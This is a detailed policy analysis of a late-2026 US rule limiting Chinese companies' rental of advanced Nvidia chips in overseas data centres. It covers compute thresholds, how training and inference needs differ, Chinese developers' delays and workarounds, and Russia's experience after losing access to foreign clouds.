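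The case is strongest for the 910C. Epoch AI reports that Huawei got about $500 million of wafers from TSMC through Sophgo, in breach of US controls. The 950 is too new to be on the list, but the argument would apply to it too, since its total processing performance (TPP) of about 8,000 is well above the 4,800 threshold of the main control on advanced chips.

Inside China the warning has had little visible effect. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent have all ordered Ascend chips, which Beijing encourages. In May 2025 China's commerce ministry responded to the guidance by warning that anyone who helped enforce it might be breaking Chinese sanctions law. A multinational company with customers in both countries could therefore face penalties whichever country's warning it followed.

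The threat matters more in countries that depend on Nvidia. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national project with 3,000 Ascend chips, but the minister's office withdrew the remarks about Huawei a day later. By September 2026 Malaysia was again considering Huawei hardware for its state AI project. A government may take that risk, but a data-centre operator in Johor has more to lose, because it could lose the American chips in the rest of its building if it installs Ascends for a Chinese tenant.

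## How the effects differ by type of work

Training a large new model takes thousands of fast chips working together for weeks. Answering a chatbot's users takes many small groups of chips, and the groups exchange little data with each other. A company that loses its rented Nvidia chips can therefore replace them far more easily for answering users than for training. The table gives typical needs, though individual jobs vary a great deal.

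| Work | Chips in one job | Links between chips | Usual limit on speed | Near users? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining a frontier model | Thousands | Very fast across the whole cluster | Arithmetic and links | No |
| Reinforcement learning | Hundreds or thousands, in separate groups | Fast within each group | Memory bandwidth | No |
| Fine-tuning a small model | One to eight | Modest | Memory size | No |
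| Inference | One to 72 for each copy of the model | Fast within each copy | Memory bandwidth | For live chat |
| Recommendation | A few for each copy | Modest | Memory size | Yes |
| Scientific simulation | A few to thousands | Often very fast | 64-bit arithmetic | No |

### Pretraining and the threshold

Pretraining is the first and largest stage in building a language model. The model processes trillions of tokens and, after each batch, adjusts its parameters, the numbers that store what it has learned. The chips must exchange results at every step, so one slow link can delay all the chips.

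A data centre abroad may supply up to 757 H100s to Chinese companies without a licence. An H100 does about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second on 16-bit numbers. If a training program achieves 40% of that rate for 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, the chips perform

757 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that training DeepSeek's R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ operations, and speculates that OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model, took ten times as many. Epoch AI also estimates that Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶.

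| Model | Operations in training | Time needed on 757 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 × 10²⁴ | 5 months |
| OpenAI o1 | 4 × 10²⁵ (a guess) | 4 years |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 53 years |

Training with 8-bit numbers, as many developers now do, would cut these times by up to half. A Chinese company could therefore still train a model like R1 below the threshold, but R1 is nearly two years old. Epoch AI estimates that the computing used for frontier models grows about fivefold a year, so the newest American models have very likely used more computing than Grok 4.

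The calculation also overstates what the small cluster can do, because it leaves out the many experiments a developer runs before the final training run. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* reaches that conclusion about two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu). A company limited to 757 chips would have to run its experiments on them too.

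Recent Chinese models seem to have needed far more than the threshold allows. Before training starts, a program fills a model with random numbers, and their order depends on how many processing units the GPU has. Some of those numbers survive training, for example in the part of the model that handles symbols absent from its training data. UnemploymentLabs, an independent research group, used them to identify the hardware used for published models. Six models released since April 2026 by DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group matched Blackwell chips, according to The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips*.

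The identification of the hardware looks sound. For one DeepSeek model, a real B300 reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows of numbers exactly, and the method gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware (*В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026)). The estimates of chip numbers are much weaker. They are 4,500 for Moonshot's Kimi K3, 3,000 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and about 12,000 for the five largest runs together. They depend on the assumption that the chips that created the starting numbers also did the training, and the researchers say they are not confident in the estimates. If the Kimi K3 estimate is roughly right and each chip has a B200's rating, that cluster was 13 times the new threshold.

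Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Blackwell chips belonging to two Chinese firms, according to people who spoke to The Information, as reported by Tom's Hardware. Neither firm had enough chips, so Moonshot had to connect eight-chip servers across several data centres. The report implies that these data centres were in China, but this evidence doesn't establish where they were. If they were in China, the November rule would not have stopped Kimi K3. The account also shows how much trouble a developer will take to assemble one large cluster.

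### Moonshot's and Z.ai's next models

Moonshot may still be the company with the most to lose. It rents its computing power and prefers overseas providers, according to a person with knowledge of its operations quoted in a Reuters report published by The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. The person said the company expects the gap between major releases to grow from the usual six months to 12 or more if it loses all overseas computing, because capacity in China could not make up the difference. They estimated that Kimi K4 would be released around the middle of 2027.

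That is one anonymous person's account of an internal expectation, and it describes the worst case. Some providers may get licences, and a Chinese company can still rent in the United States. But The Information reported that Moonshot had already scrapped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia. At the late-November index price of $7.19 an hour, that sum would rent about 2,400 B300s for a year, more than ten times what one data centre may now supply without a licence. Moonshot has looked harder for chips in Europe, where the limit also applies, and plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about training on their processors.

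Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model of roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November, two people told Reuters. One of them attributed its delay partly to better safeguards against distillation, the practice of training a model on a stronger model's answers. The rule took effect on 19 November, so it is very unlikely to have caused the model to miss its planned November release. It may contribute to a further delay, from a hoped-for release by the end of the year to the first quarter of 2027 or later, but only one person has predicted that delay.

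Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told VOA that safeguards against distillation affect the later stages of training, and therefore the smaller releases between flagship models, while limits on remote computing affect the pretraining of flagship models. If so, the rule should affect models mainly in 2027. Paul Triolo, a consultant at DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba depend most on overseas Nvidia chips, whereas Z.ai and DeepSeek have worked with Huawei on Ascend systems.

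Large companies are better able to cope than smaller developers. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are believed to hold large stocks of advanced Nvidia chips, according to Mint's *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*. Even so, Tencent's president said that training of its Hunyuan models would slow. Smaller developers lose money and need to release new models regularly to attract investors, so a long gap between releases could threaten their survival.

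Engineers at DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba said their research had repeatedly slowed during the past year, partly for lack of chips, according to *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. Some future delays would have happened even without the rule, and nobody outside these companies will be able to separate them cleanly from the delays it causes.

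Large clusters of Chinese chips are the obvious substitute, and companies have begun to try them. According to the same report, DeepSeek failed to train R2 on Ascend chips but has been training its next flagship, V5, on them. Alibaba's chief executive says the company is training the next Qwen models on its own chips. Meituan, a delivery company, says it trained its LongCat-2.0 model entirely on clusters of its own AI chips, according to Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI*.

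Until this year, Chinese developers seldom pretrained large models on domestic chips, though they often used them for inference, according to *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026). The only model they found that was trained entirely on domestic chips, Z.ai's image generator GLM-Image, has 16 billion parameters, probably 10 to 100 times fewer than the company's largest models. Their evidence is indirect, since job advertisements show which skills a company wants but little about how many chips it runs. DeepSeek's V5 will be a much better test, provided the company discloses how much of the training took place on Huawei's Ascend chips.

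### Six months of lead

The headline of ChinaTalk's November analysis attributes six months of American lead to the rule. The underlying model covers only computing power in clusters of more than 2,000 chips. The delay is how much longer the rule would make China take to reach a given amount of that computing power. For example, if China reached a certain level in June instead of March, the delay would be three months.

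The length of the delay depends mostly on how much of China's rented computing the rule stops. Every ten percentage points stopped adds a little over a month to the delay at the end of 2028, so a six-month delay implies that the rule stops somewhat more than half. ChinaTalk thinks the rule legally covers nearly all the large rented clusters it can identify, so the renting that continues would be due to licences, leaks and a loose reading of the exception for recommendation systems. Leaks could be large. Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company under criminal investigation in the United States, reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips.

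A much cruder calculation can give a similar answer. If China's large-cluster computing doubles every year and rented chips would have supplied half of it by the end of 2028, stopping 55% of the renting removes 27.5% of the total, which takes about 5.6 months to make up. If rented chips had stayed at today's third, the delay would be about 3.5 months. The estimate therefore depends heavily on how fast renting would have grown without the rule. SemiAnalysis had expected overseas leasing by China's big internet companies to double by 2029, to nearly 4 gigawatts. That growth seems too slow to produce a six-month delay, although computing would grow faster than power use because each new generation of chips does more work per watt.

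ChinaTalk's estimate of a six-month delay leaves out the new limits on foreign chip factories, which would lengthen the delay. ChinaTalk also warns that the gap in what models can do is probably narrower than the gap in computing, so the estimate doesn't measure a delay in Chinese AI abilities.

### Post-training and reinforcement learning

After pretraining, developers teach a model to follow instructions, reason and use tools. Much of this post-training is now reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and training makes successful attempts more likely. Generating the attempts is inference, so separate servers can do it and send the results to a smaller central cluster that updates the model. The developer therefore needs fewer chips in one place than for pretraining.

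Older and domestic chips are useful for post-training, which Wu and colleagues name as one of the exceptions to the rule that Chinese developers train large models on Nvidia hardware. In *Ban the H20*, Somala argued in 2025 that China's scattered data centres, a handicap in pretraining, would become more valuable as reinforcement learning and AI agents raised demand for steady inference. The shortages of 2026 support the prediction that demand would rise, but it is harder to tell whether operators have filled the scattered sites with this work.

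Distillation has let developers do post-training with less compute, and it needs little data. Epoch AI reports that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1, and that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic said in September that it had seen nearly 200 million exchanges linked to suspected distillation by Chinese developers. According to a Reuters source, Moonshot has now turned to Google's and Meta's models because Anthropic's and OpenAI's have become harder to copy. Moonshot has denied that Kimi K3's gains came from distillation.

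Distillation helps a developer by giving it a stronger model to learn from, since writing the answers itself takes little computing. In Nvidia's published benchmarks, a server with eight B300s running DeepSeek-R1 produces about 70,000 tokens a second, so it could write 100 billion tokens in 16 or 17 days. A developer that cannot copy a stronger model has to train its own by trial and error, which takes many more attempts. The crackdown on distillation therefore raises demand for computing just as the November rule reduces the supply, and together the two measures should slow Chinese developers more than either would alone.

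### Inference

Memory bandwidth limits how fast a chip generates an answer. It matters more as a conversation grows, because for each new token the chip rereads the data it has stored about all the earlier ones. Somala reports that the H20 has a fraction of an H100's computing power but, when serving few users at once, produces up to 20% more tokens a second and cuts the wait between tokens by a quarter. This is why so many other chips can be used for inference, including old A800s and the Ascends that DeepSeek already uses for live traffic.

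Fast links between chips matter less for bulk work. In Nvidia's benchmarks with DeepSeek-R1, a B200 in an ordinary eight-chip server produces about 7,300 tokens a second, while a closely related chip in a 72-chip rack produces about 6,800. The rack is worth its price when each user wants a fast reply. Nvidia says the cost per token is up to 35 times lower on its newest Blackwell racks than on the H100's generation, with the biggest savings in quick-response uses such as coding agents (IT-Online's *Blackwell Ultra delivers better performance, cost savings* (2026)).

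That figure comes from the seller and describes the best case. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Shows Blackwell Slashing AI Inference Costs By 10X With Open Models* found that the customer behind an earlier claim of tenfold savings had also changed its model, number format and software. The Institute for Progress estimates that a Chinese developer using H200s instead of the best American systems would pay about 50% more for training and between one and five times as much for inference, depending on the work. A company that summarises documents overnight may lose almost nothing by staying on older chips, while one that sells a fast coding agent could have costs several times higher than a rival's.

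The threshold also leaves more room for inference than for training. It allows 222 B300s, enough for 27 eight-chip servers. At benchmark speed, these would generate about 160 billion tokens a day with DeepSeek-R1, or 160 million answers of 1,000 tokens. A live service would generate much less because requests arrive unevenly and users expect quick replies. For long answers, an operator could get more output from other chips, because the threshold limits arithmetic performance but not memory. For example, it allows 757 H200s, which have twice the combined memory bandwidth of 222 B300s.

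A developer can also split inference among several unconnected operators, each below the threshold, because copies of a model don't need to communicate with each other. Using the same operators for one training run would require connecting their sites, and BIS could then count them together. Splitting inference this way would be impractical for a service as large as DeepSeek's or ByteDance's because it would need too many small operators, and ChinaTalk considers the threshold low enough to cover large inference deployments.

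Published weights offer another way around the restrictions. Anyone can download them, so an American or European company can run a Chinese model on its own Nvidia chips for its own customers. Mint made this point in 2025 about DeepSeek and Kimi models on Hugging Face, after the loss of the H20 had left both developers struggling to serve users. Foreign users of those models should notice little change after the November rule, but the Chinese developer earns nothing when someone else runs its model.

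A shortage of training chips also affects users in China, because developers can move chips between training models and serving users. Since mid-November DeepSeek has limited the length of documents its chatbot accepts, and people familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal that it was giving priority to training. Moonshot suspended new subscriptions soon after releasing Kimi K3 in July and apologised in October for limiting use of K3's successor. Most of these limits came before the rule, but they suggest that if developers lose large clusters abroad, part of the effect will be quotas and slow replies for users in China.

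### Paying for chips that are available now

Developers can plan training runs months ahead, but serving users requires chips as soon as demand arrives. Rental prices suggest that customers will pay extra for immediate access. From 1 October the neocloud Nebius charged $4.50 an hour for an H100 on demand, according to Asianet Newsable. That was 27% above the median advertised price in mid-October and 64% above the index of actual transactions. Its B300 price of $9.50 was 23% above the Liquid Compute index at the end of October. Some of the premium may reflect Nebius's service or reputation, and some on-demand customers are running short experiments rather than serving users.

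H200 rents more than doubled between January and October, while H100 rents rose only 35%, according to Ornn figures reported by Asianet Newsable. The two chips have the same arithmetic speed, but the H200 has more and faster memory. The most likely explanation is that inference customers were paying for memory, since customers who needed only arithmetic speed would have had no reason to bid up the H200 so much more.

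In December Elon Musk asked providers to rent capacity to SpaceX for its Grok chatbot, so that the company could keep its own unrented chips for training. He wanted only GB300s that were "actually online right now", IBTimes UK reports. He offered no price, so the appeal is evidence only of urgency. Still, companies with similar needs might replace Chinese tenants abroad. They would value a working cluster in Johor more than one opening next summer, which should limit how far denying Chinese tenants access lowers rents there, at least for owners whose chips are already installed.

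### Fine-tuning, recommendation and science

Fine-tuning adapts a finished model to a narrower job, such as marking essays, by training it a little more on examples. Dan Sheppard (2026) of the cloud company Akamai writes in *Why GPU Card Counts Matter for Real AI Workloads* that one workstation card with 96 gigabytes of memory can run a model of up to 70 billion parameters. He recommends plans of one to eight cards for most production work. Akamai rents out those cards, but the point about size is uncontroversial.

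The rule has so far had little effect on companies that build on other people's models. Jia Zijian, founder of the Chinese education company Inspired AI, told AFP that few of them train their own models and that those who do "don't need very high-end computing power" (The Korea Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* (2026)). They can rent older Nvidia chips in China, where an H100 cost no more in October than it did abroad.

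A Chinese company that needs only a few chips could still be refused by a data centre abroad, because the threshold applies to all of the data centre's Chinese customers combined. If 75 start-ups each rented ten H100s, they would use 750 of the 757 permitted chips, and the operator would have to refuse another start-up of the same size or apply for a licence.

Recommendation systems must answer small requests within a fraction of a second, so their chips have to be fairly near the users. The rule's exception for these systems lets ByteDance keep serving TikTok's feeds from South-East Asia, if BIS accepts that the chips do nothing else. The exception may also help ByteDance train models, because any feed it moves onto exempt chips abroad frees ordinary chips for training. Chris McGuire said on ChinaTalk's podcast that a broad interpretation of the exception could create "a loophole you can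 drive a Mack truck through".

Some scientific computing, such as simulating weather, materials or nuclear reactions, usually requires 64-bit calculations, and recent AI chips devote less hardware to these. Nvidia plans a separate version of its Rubin chip for simulations and expects to sell it in 2028, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026). Until then, losing access to the newest AI chips should matter less to a climate modeller than to an AI developer such as Moonshot.

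The other kind is applied AI research, which universities and institutes often do on a few cards. The *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) from C4ADS, a Washington research group that studies illicit trade, lists some of their attempts to buy restricted chips. A state telecommunications institute awarded a contract for four A100s, and Shanghai Maritime University sought two A800s and ten gaming cards for the remote control of container terminals. At October's prices in China, four A100s would rent for about $2,900 a month. Blocking access to rented clusters abroad barely affects users on this scale, who were probably already renting or buying at home.

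### Can better methods replace chips?

Chinese models trail American ones by less than the difference in computing power would suggest. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the gap at about six and a half months, even though the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power. R1 may have needed only a tenth of o1's training computation. If developers can do the same work with far fewer chips, restricting access should matter less than the calculation above implies.

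At fivefold growth a year, a sixteenfold difference in computing equals about 21 months of growth, but the models are only six and a half months apart, a discount of roughly three to one. If that ratio held, ChinaTalk's six-month delay in computing would set Chinese models back by only two months. The comparison is loose because it mixes a country's total computing with the size of single training runs. It also assumes that Chinese developers can keep catching up by the methods they have used so far.

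*Keeping up with the GPTs* considers three ways for a developer with a tenth of its rivals' computing to compete. It could invent better algorithms faster, but experiments also need computing, and its richer rivals have at least as many good researchers. It could copy published or leaked ideas, but its rivals can copy its ideas too. The third way, distillation, is the only one that clearly favours the developer with less computing. Epoch AI guesses that it reduces the computing needed severalfold, which is not enough to close a tenfold gap.

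Distillation also works less well as the copy gets smaller. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, an American mathematics competition. Distilled versions scored 72.6% with 32 billion parameters, 55.5% with 7 billion and 28.9% with 1.5 billion. Copies also tend to do worse outside the tests their makers had in mind. American companies have started to keep their best models away from copiers altogether.

More efficient designs are a better hope, because no foreign company can withdraw them. Z.ai claims that its GLM-5.4, released in November with 750 billion parameters, matches models with 2 to 3 trillion. But developers usually use the computing power they save to build larger models. Z.ai's decision to make GLM-5.5 four times the size of GLM-5.4 suggests that efficiency alone is not enough. Moonshot credits its progress to better architecture, yet its Kimi K3 is the largest open model in the world, with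 2.8 trillion parameters, according to The Information.

American developers also find ways to use less computing, so a saving helps only temporarily. At fivefold growth a year in the computing used for frontier models, even a tenfold improvement in efficiency that rivals never copied would offset only 17 months of growth. The gap may already be widening. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* cites a September estimate by Mozilla that open models were three to six months behind the frontier, and reports that the gap could grow to nine months. On the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scores 47. The firm changed its tests recently, so these scores are weak evidence of the trend.

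Efficiency helps most when the task stays the same. A company that wants its software to sort invoices correctly needs fewer chips every year, and the chips it can get in China will eventually be enough. Chan testified to a US House committee in 2026 that limited computing is one reason Chinese industry puts so much effort into efficient models, wide adoption and AI in physical products. Moonshot has a harder task, because the models it wants to match keep improving and their makers can use every efficient method that Moonshot publishes.

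## Russia, India, Europe and other places that lost access or fear losing it

Chinese companies lost the right to buy the best chips in 2022 but could rent them abroad for four more years. Russian companies lost most of their ability to buy or rent them within weeks of the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, so there is a longer record in Russia of what happens after foreign clouds leave. India, the Gulf states and the European Union still have access, though the US government has at times proposed limits that would have covered all or part of each. All three expect large new data centres.

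### Russia after the foreign clouds left

Amazon and Microsoft had stopped accepting new cloud contracts in Russia within two weeks of its invasion of Ukraine, according to Haider and Modrich (2022), who quoted analysts expecting the companies to cut off existing customers next. The United States banned sales of advanced chips to Russia that year, and Taiwan and South Korea followed.

Customers immediately turned to local providers. The mobile operator MTS received ten times as many requests to move to its cloud in the week to 4 March as in an ordinary February week, and its rival MegaFon saw demand rise fivefold, according to figures collected by ICT.Moscow, a technology portal. Rostelecom, another large telecoms company, saw no increase. The companies reported these figures themselves, and many requests never become contracts.

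Ordinary cloud computing became only slightly more expensive. Yandex, the Russian internet company, raised the price of Microsoft software on its cloud by 60% on 22 March 2022 because Microsoft had raised its rouble prices (Yandex Cloud's *22 марта изменятся цены на продукты и лицензии Microsoft* (2022)). Its next general price increase came in May 2025 and was at most 12.5%, although Yandex Cloud (2025) said the industry's costs had risen roughly 35% since 2022. Prices for most of the affected services rose another 5% to 8% in May 2026, while some AI prices did not change, according to BTW Media. The 2025 and 2026 increases together come to at most 22%.

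Other providers raised prices faster. www1.ru (2026), citing the newspaper Kommersant, reports increases of 30–40% for some services and attributes them to more expensive components and a market controlled by a few companies. The five largest providers held about 70% of the market in 2024, according to the consultancy iKS-Consulting.

### What an accelerator costs in Russia

GPU prices rose more. The average rent for a GPU in a large Russian cloud was about 100,000 roubles a month until the third quarter of 2025 and more than 130,000 by the end of the year, according to estimates by the provider Turbo Oblako in CNews' *Аналитика «Турбо Облака»: стоимость аренды облачных видеокарт в России выросла на 27%* (2026). The average rose because clouds had just begun renting out the H200, at about 500,000 roubles a month. Rent per gigabyte of GPU memory fell by 5% over the year, so customers who kept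 their old cards probably paid no more.

The Russian H200 price is roughly $9 per GPU-hour at about 76 roubles to the dollar, a rate from early 2026. A Chinese customer paid $3.30 in October 2026, after H200 rents abroad had more than doubled. The Russian price covers a virtual machine with ordinary processors, memory and support, while the Chinese customer rented 128 bare servers, so sanctions explain only part of the gap, though probably a good part.

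Rents for older chips followed the world market more closely. The average customer of the provider Reg.Oblako paid 2.3 million roubles a month for dedicated GPU servers in the first five months of 2026, 64% more than a year earlier, according to Kommersant's *ИИ разгоняет ускорители* (2026). Much of that increase came from customers choosing bigger machines. Another provider, MWS Cloud, said that advanced GPU servers had become 30–50% more expensive. H100 rents outside Russia rose by up to about 50%, from just under $2 an hour in January to nearly $3 by August, according to figures from Silicon Data in *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026). The worldwide rise is therefore enough to explain the Russian one.

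Prices for new servers show the effect of the restrictions more directly. Oleg Lyubimov, who runs the Russian cloud company Selectel, said in October 2026 that an Nvidia server for large models cost at least $1 million in Russia and $450,000 to $500,000 in the United States, according to SecurityLab's *Серверы с NVIDIA для российского ИИ подорожали до миллиона долларов* (2026). Memory prices had risen five- to sevenfold worldwide, more than doubling the average cost of a server. Lyubimov attributed the remaining difference between Russian and US prices to export restrictions, and said that Nvidia had begun to track shipments more closely in mid-2026.

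Lyubimov did not name the chip. If it was the H200, the Russian price was about 10% higher than the $898,000 that an H200 server cost in Shenzhen in September, which would fit with Russian buyers getting servers from Chinese dealers and paying for shipping. Stan reports that a vendor in Shenzhen said Russians and Iranians buy Nvidia chips there.

Lyubimov estimates that cloud prices rose by only 10–15% in the year to October. Igor Dorofeev, president of a Russian data-centre association, said the rise was small because providers compete, they bought much of their equipment before its price rose, and customers cannot afford more. Only the last reason fits the two-market example. If the other two matter more, rents should rise as providers replace old machines.

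### Fast growth, mostly on Nvidia chips

Russian providers have grown quickly, although the estimates measure different things:

| Market in Russia | Size in billions of roubles | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| All cloud infrastructure, 2024 | 165.6 | 36% |
| All cloud infrastructure, 2025 | 226.9 | Nearly 37% |
| GPU services in public clouds, 2025 | 8.2 | 69% |
| Rental of dedicated GPU servers, 2025 | 17 | Forecast to double in 2026 |
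| Purchases of AI servers, 2025 | About 60 (vendors say 30 to 40) | More than sevenfold |

The first row comes from iKS-Consulting's estimate in www1.ru's *В России зафиксирован рост облачных сервисов* (2024), and the second from the provider Cloud4Y (2026). The public-cloud figure is from a study by Selectel and the research firm Apple Hills Digital, summarised in Открытые системы's *Selectel* (2026). Kommersant's *Аренда интеллекта* (2026) reports Reg.Oblako's estimate for dedicated servers, and RB.ru's *Средний чек на вычислительные мощности для ИИ в России вырос на 64%* (2026) reports the purchases.

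The market is clearly growing, but how fast is uncertain because some of these figures conflict. The Selectel study counts 3.9 billion roubles of dedicated GPU servers in public clouds, while Reg.Oblako's total for dedicated servers is more than four times that. MWS Cloud told Kommersant that the market for GPU equipment on customers' own premises, both bought and rented, grew by only a quarter in 2025, to more than 112 billion roubles.

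The market is also small. Spending of 8.2 billion roubles is about $108 million, enough to rent about 4,100 H100s for a year at $3 an hour. ByteDance's one reported cluster in Malaysia has 36,000 faster chips. The Selectel study puts all Russian cloud services for AI at 65.5 billion roubles, but the providers' own subsidiaries and affiliates accounted for 40.8 billion of that.

The departure of Amazon and Microsoft explains part of the growth. A Russian company that can't open or pay for a foreign account has to choose between a domestic cloud and its own servers. But iKS-Consulting names demand for AI as the main cause, and that demand also drove cloud growth in countries that kept their access. GPU servers in Russian clouds grew by an average of 48% a year between 2022 and 2025, but the figures do not separate the two causes.

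Four years after foreign clouds left Russia, domestic investment had grown severalfold, but the chips still came from Nvidia. Nvidia's H200, A100 and L40S cards were the most popular at Turbo Oblako in 2025. ServerNews' *Спрос на GPU-инфраструктуру в России за год взлетел в шесть раз* (2026) reports that about 63% of Reg.Oblako customers use the RTX A4000, a modest Nvidia workstation card, and that Russia has plenty of entry-level cards but a shortage of the powerful ones needed to train large models.

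A Wall Street Journal analysis of UN trade data, republished in the Hindustan Times as *Putin Wanted AI Supremacy*, found that Russian imports of GPUs and other chips used for AI were 84% lower in 2024 than before the war. The share supplied by China and Hong Kong rose from 22% in 2021 to 92% in 2024. In December 2026 the Finnish broadcaster Yle used customs records to count more than €100 million of Nvidia products that had reached Russia since the invasion through over 300 companies, according to Report's *Yle* (2026). That must be a small part of the trade if Russians really spent 60 billion roubles, about $790 million, on AI servers in 2025 alone. Customs records probably miss many Nvidia chips inside other brands' servers.

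The Russian firm Kodik says in CNews' *Российский бизнес ищет новые каналы поставок GPU-серверов* (2026) that imports of GPU servers without the maker's consent fell from thousands in 2024 to tens in 2026, and that delivery now takes six months instead of two. The fall is hard to reconcile with the spending figures. If spending in 2025 was seven times that of 2024, Russians spent about $113 million on AI servers in 2024, which would buy thousands only if most were cheap. Kodik may also be describing only one channel, since Lyubimov says deliveries remain possible at a price. If Kodik is right about 2026, though, providers met this year's demand largely with machines they already had. Reg.Oblako's GPU cloud use rose about sixfold in the first half of the year, while MWS Cloud said the number of servers had hardly changed.

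### Russia's turn to Chinese chips

Large Russian companies began to look for Chinese accelerators in 2026. In April, the bank VTB started a pilot with Chinese GPUs in place of Nvidia's, according to 24 Канал's *Даже чипы заменили на китайские* (2026). VTB's deputy president, Vadim Kulik, said the GPUs performed well without much adaptation, but that bringing Chinese technology into Russia on an industrial scale was difficult.

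Countries that lose access to American chips can switch suppliers only if another supplier has chips to spare. In May Herman Gref, head of Russia's state-owned bank Sberbank, said the bank hoped to run its GigaChat model on Chinese processors. Tom's Hardware's *Russia's Sberbank wants Chinese chips for its GigaChat AI* predicts a long wait, because the likely choice, Huawei's Ascend 950, already has large orders from Chinese companies, including $5.6 billion from ByteDance.

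Russia is a long way from making its own AI chips. In late 2025 President Vladimir Putin called it unacceptable to depend critically on foreign systems and described AI as a matter of "state, technological and value sovereignty". The Wall Street Journal reports that the most advanced process Russian factories aim to have by 2030 is 28 nanometres, while Tom's Hardware reports 65, and AI chips need a far finer process than either. In January Sberbank bought 41.9% of Element, Russia's largest electronics producer, for 27 billion roubles ($356 million), but Element mostly makes parts for defence and industry.

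Russian companies also still rent cloud computing abroad. Ukraine's Foreign Intelligence Service, cited in LB.ua's *Розвідка* (2026), says they do so because they lack computing power for AI, and that their spending on all foreign IT services rose by almost a third to 75 billion roubles in the second quarter of 2026. Ukraine is at war with Russia and has an interest in showing that sanctions are working. The total also includes software, so it doesn't show how much Russian companies spend on renting GPUs. The November rule now limits how much they can rent, because Russian and Chinese customers share each data centre's allowance.

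Relying on domestic clouds was also risky. Between 8 and 11 October 2026 drones damaged three Yandex data centres, and Yandex Cloud stopped granting customers extra capacity, according to Российская газета's *Дорогие GPU и новые риски* (2026). In the Selectel study, 12% of organisations planned to give up cloud AI or were moving it to their own servers. Apple Hills Digital doesn't expect a mass departure from the cloud.

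### Iran

Iran has been under US sanctions for far longer, but there is little evidence about its computing. CircleID's *Iran Nears Completion of Internet Kill Switch Amid Protests, Says Iran International* relays a report of a hidden data centre near Tehran with 400 server racks. It says the platform uses Huawei equipment that arrived in 24 smuggled containers, and that the cloud company ArvanCloud manages the site through a front company. The reported cost was between $700 million and $1 billion, or $1.75 million to $2.5 million a rack. That is high for ordinary servers, so the total may include much besides the racks.

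The unnamed sources spoke to Iran International, a broadcaster hostile to the government, and Huawei did not respond. Even if the report is accurate, the site would host banking, payments and public services so that the country could run with its links to the outside world cut. The motive was control of the internet. Lost access to AI chips may have had nothing to do with it, and the report doesn't mention accelerators.

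### The quotas that never applied

The AI Diffusion Rule would have put most of the world under some limit. BIS released it on 13 January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. The rule required a licence to send advanced chips to any country. Lennart Heim, then a researcher at RAND, described its three groups of countries on ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*. The United States and 18 allies could buy freely. China, Russia, Iran and the other arms-embargoed countries could buy nothing, as before. All other countries, including India, Malaysia, Brazil and the Gulf states, could buy up to a national quota.

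The quota was 790 million TPP per country for 2025 to 2027, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub. That is about 49,900 H100s. A government that promised to protect the chips in line with US security interests could get up to twice as many. ByteDance's reported cluster in Malaysia would alone have used 1.6 times that country's basic quota.

Two exceptions loosened the limit. A buyer could import up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence, according to Mondaq (2025). Large cloud companies from the United States and the 18 allies could also get a single authorisation to build almost anywhere, provided they kept at least 75% of their controlled chips in the United States and allied countries and no more than 7% in any other single country. A company with a million chips could have placed up to 70,000 in India. The rule would have favoured American clouds over local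 ones in the middle group, nearly the opposite of what a government seeking its own computing wants.

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 did little to restrict renting chips through the cloud. It also controlled the weights of unpublished models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and warned cloud companies that helping a foreign customer train one might amount to an illegal export. Mondaq's *Throwing Away The Toaster* interprets this as a limit on renting to Chinese AI developers, but it would have affected only the largest training runs. DeepSeek's R1, released that same month, was trained with about a twenty-fifth of the threshold number of operations. Lennart Heim said at the time that the rule did not deal with remote access.

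Nvidia opposed the Biden-era rule on AI chip exports, as Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) reports. Chip designers and cloud companies argued that tight limits would send customers to Chinese suppliers, according to TechRound's *US Scraps Biden Rule That Limited AI Chip Exports*. That argument was weak in 2025, because Chinese factories could not make enough chips even for China. Friendly countries had a better complaint, because the rule left Israel, Iceland and 17 of the EU's 27 members out of the top group. Germany could therefore buy chips freely, but Poland could not.

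Heim replied that the rule would have removed paperwork for some companies. Exporters to the Gulf had needed a licence for each shipment since 2023, and under the new system Microsoft could have built in the United Arab Emirates with one approval. Jimmy Goodrich, a RAND consultant on the same programme, argued that BIS could not look for diverted chips without first knowing where the data centres were, and that it could learn this only through a worldwide scheme.

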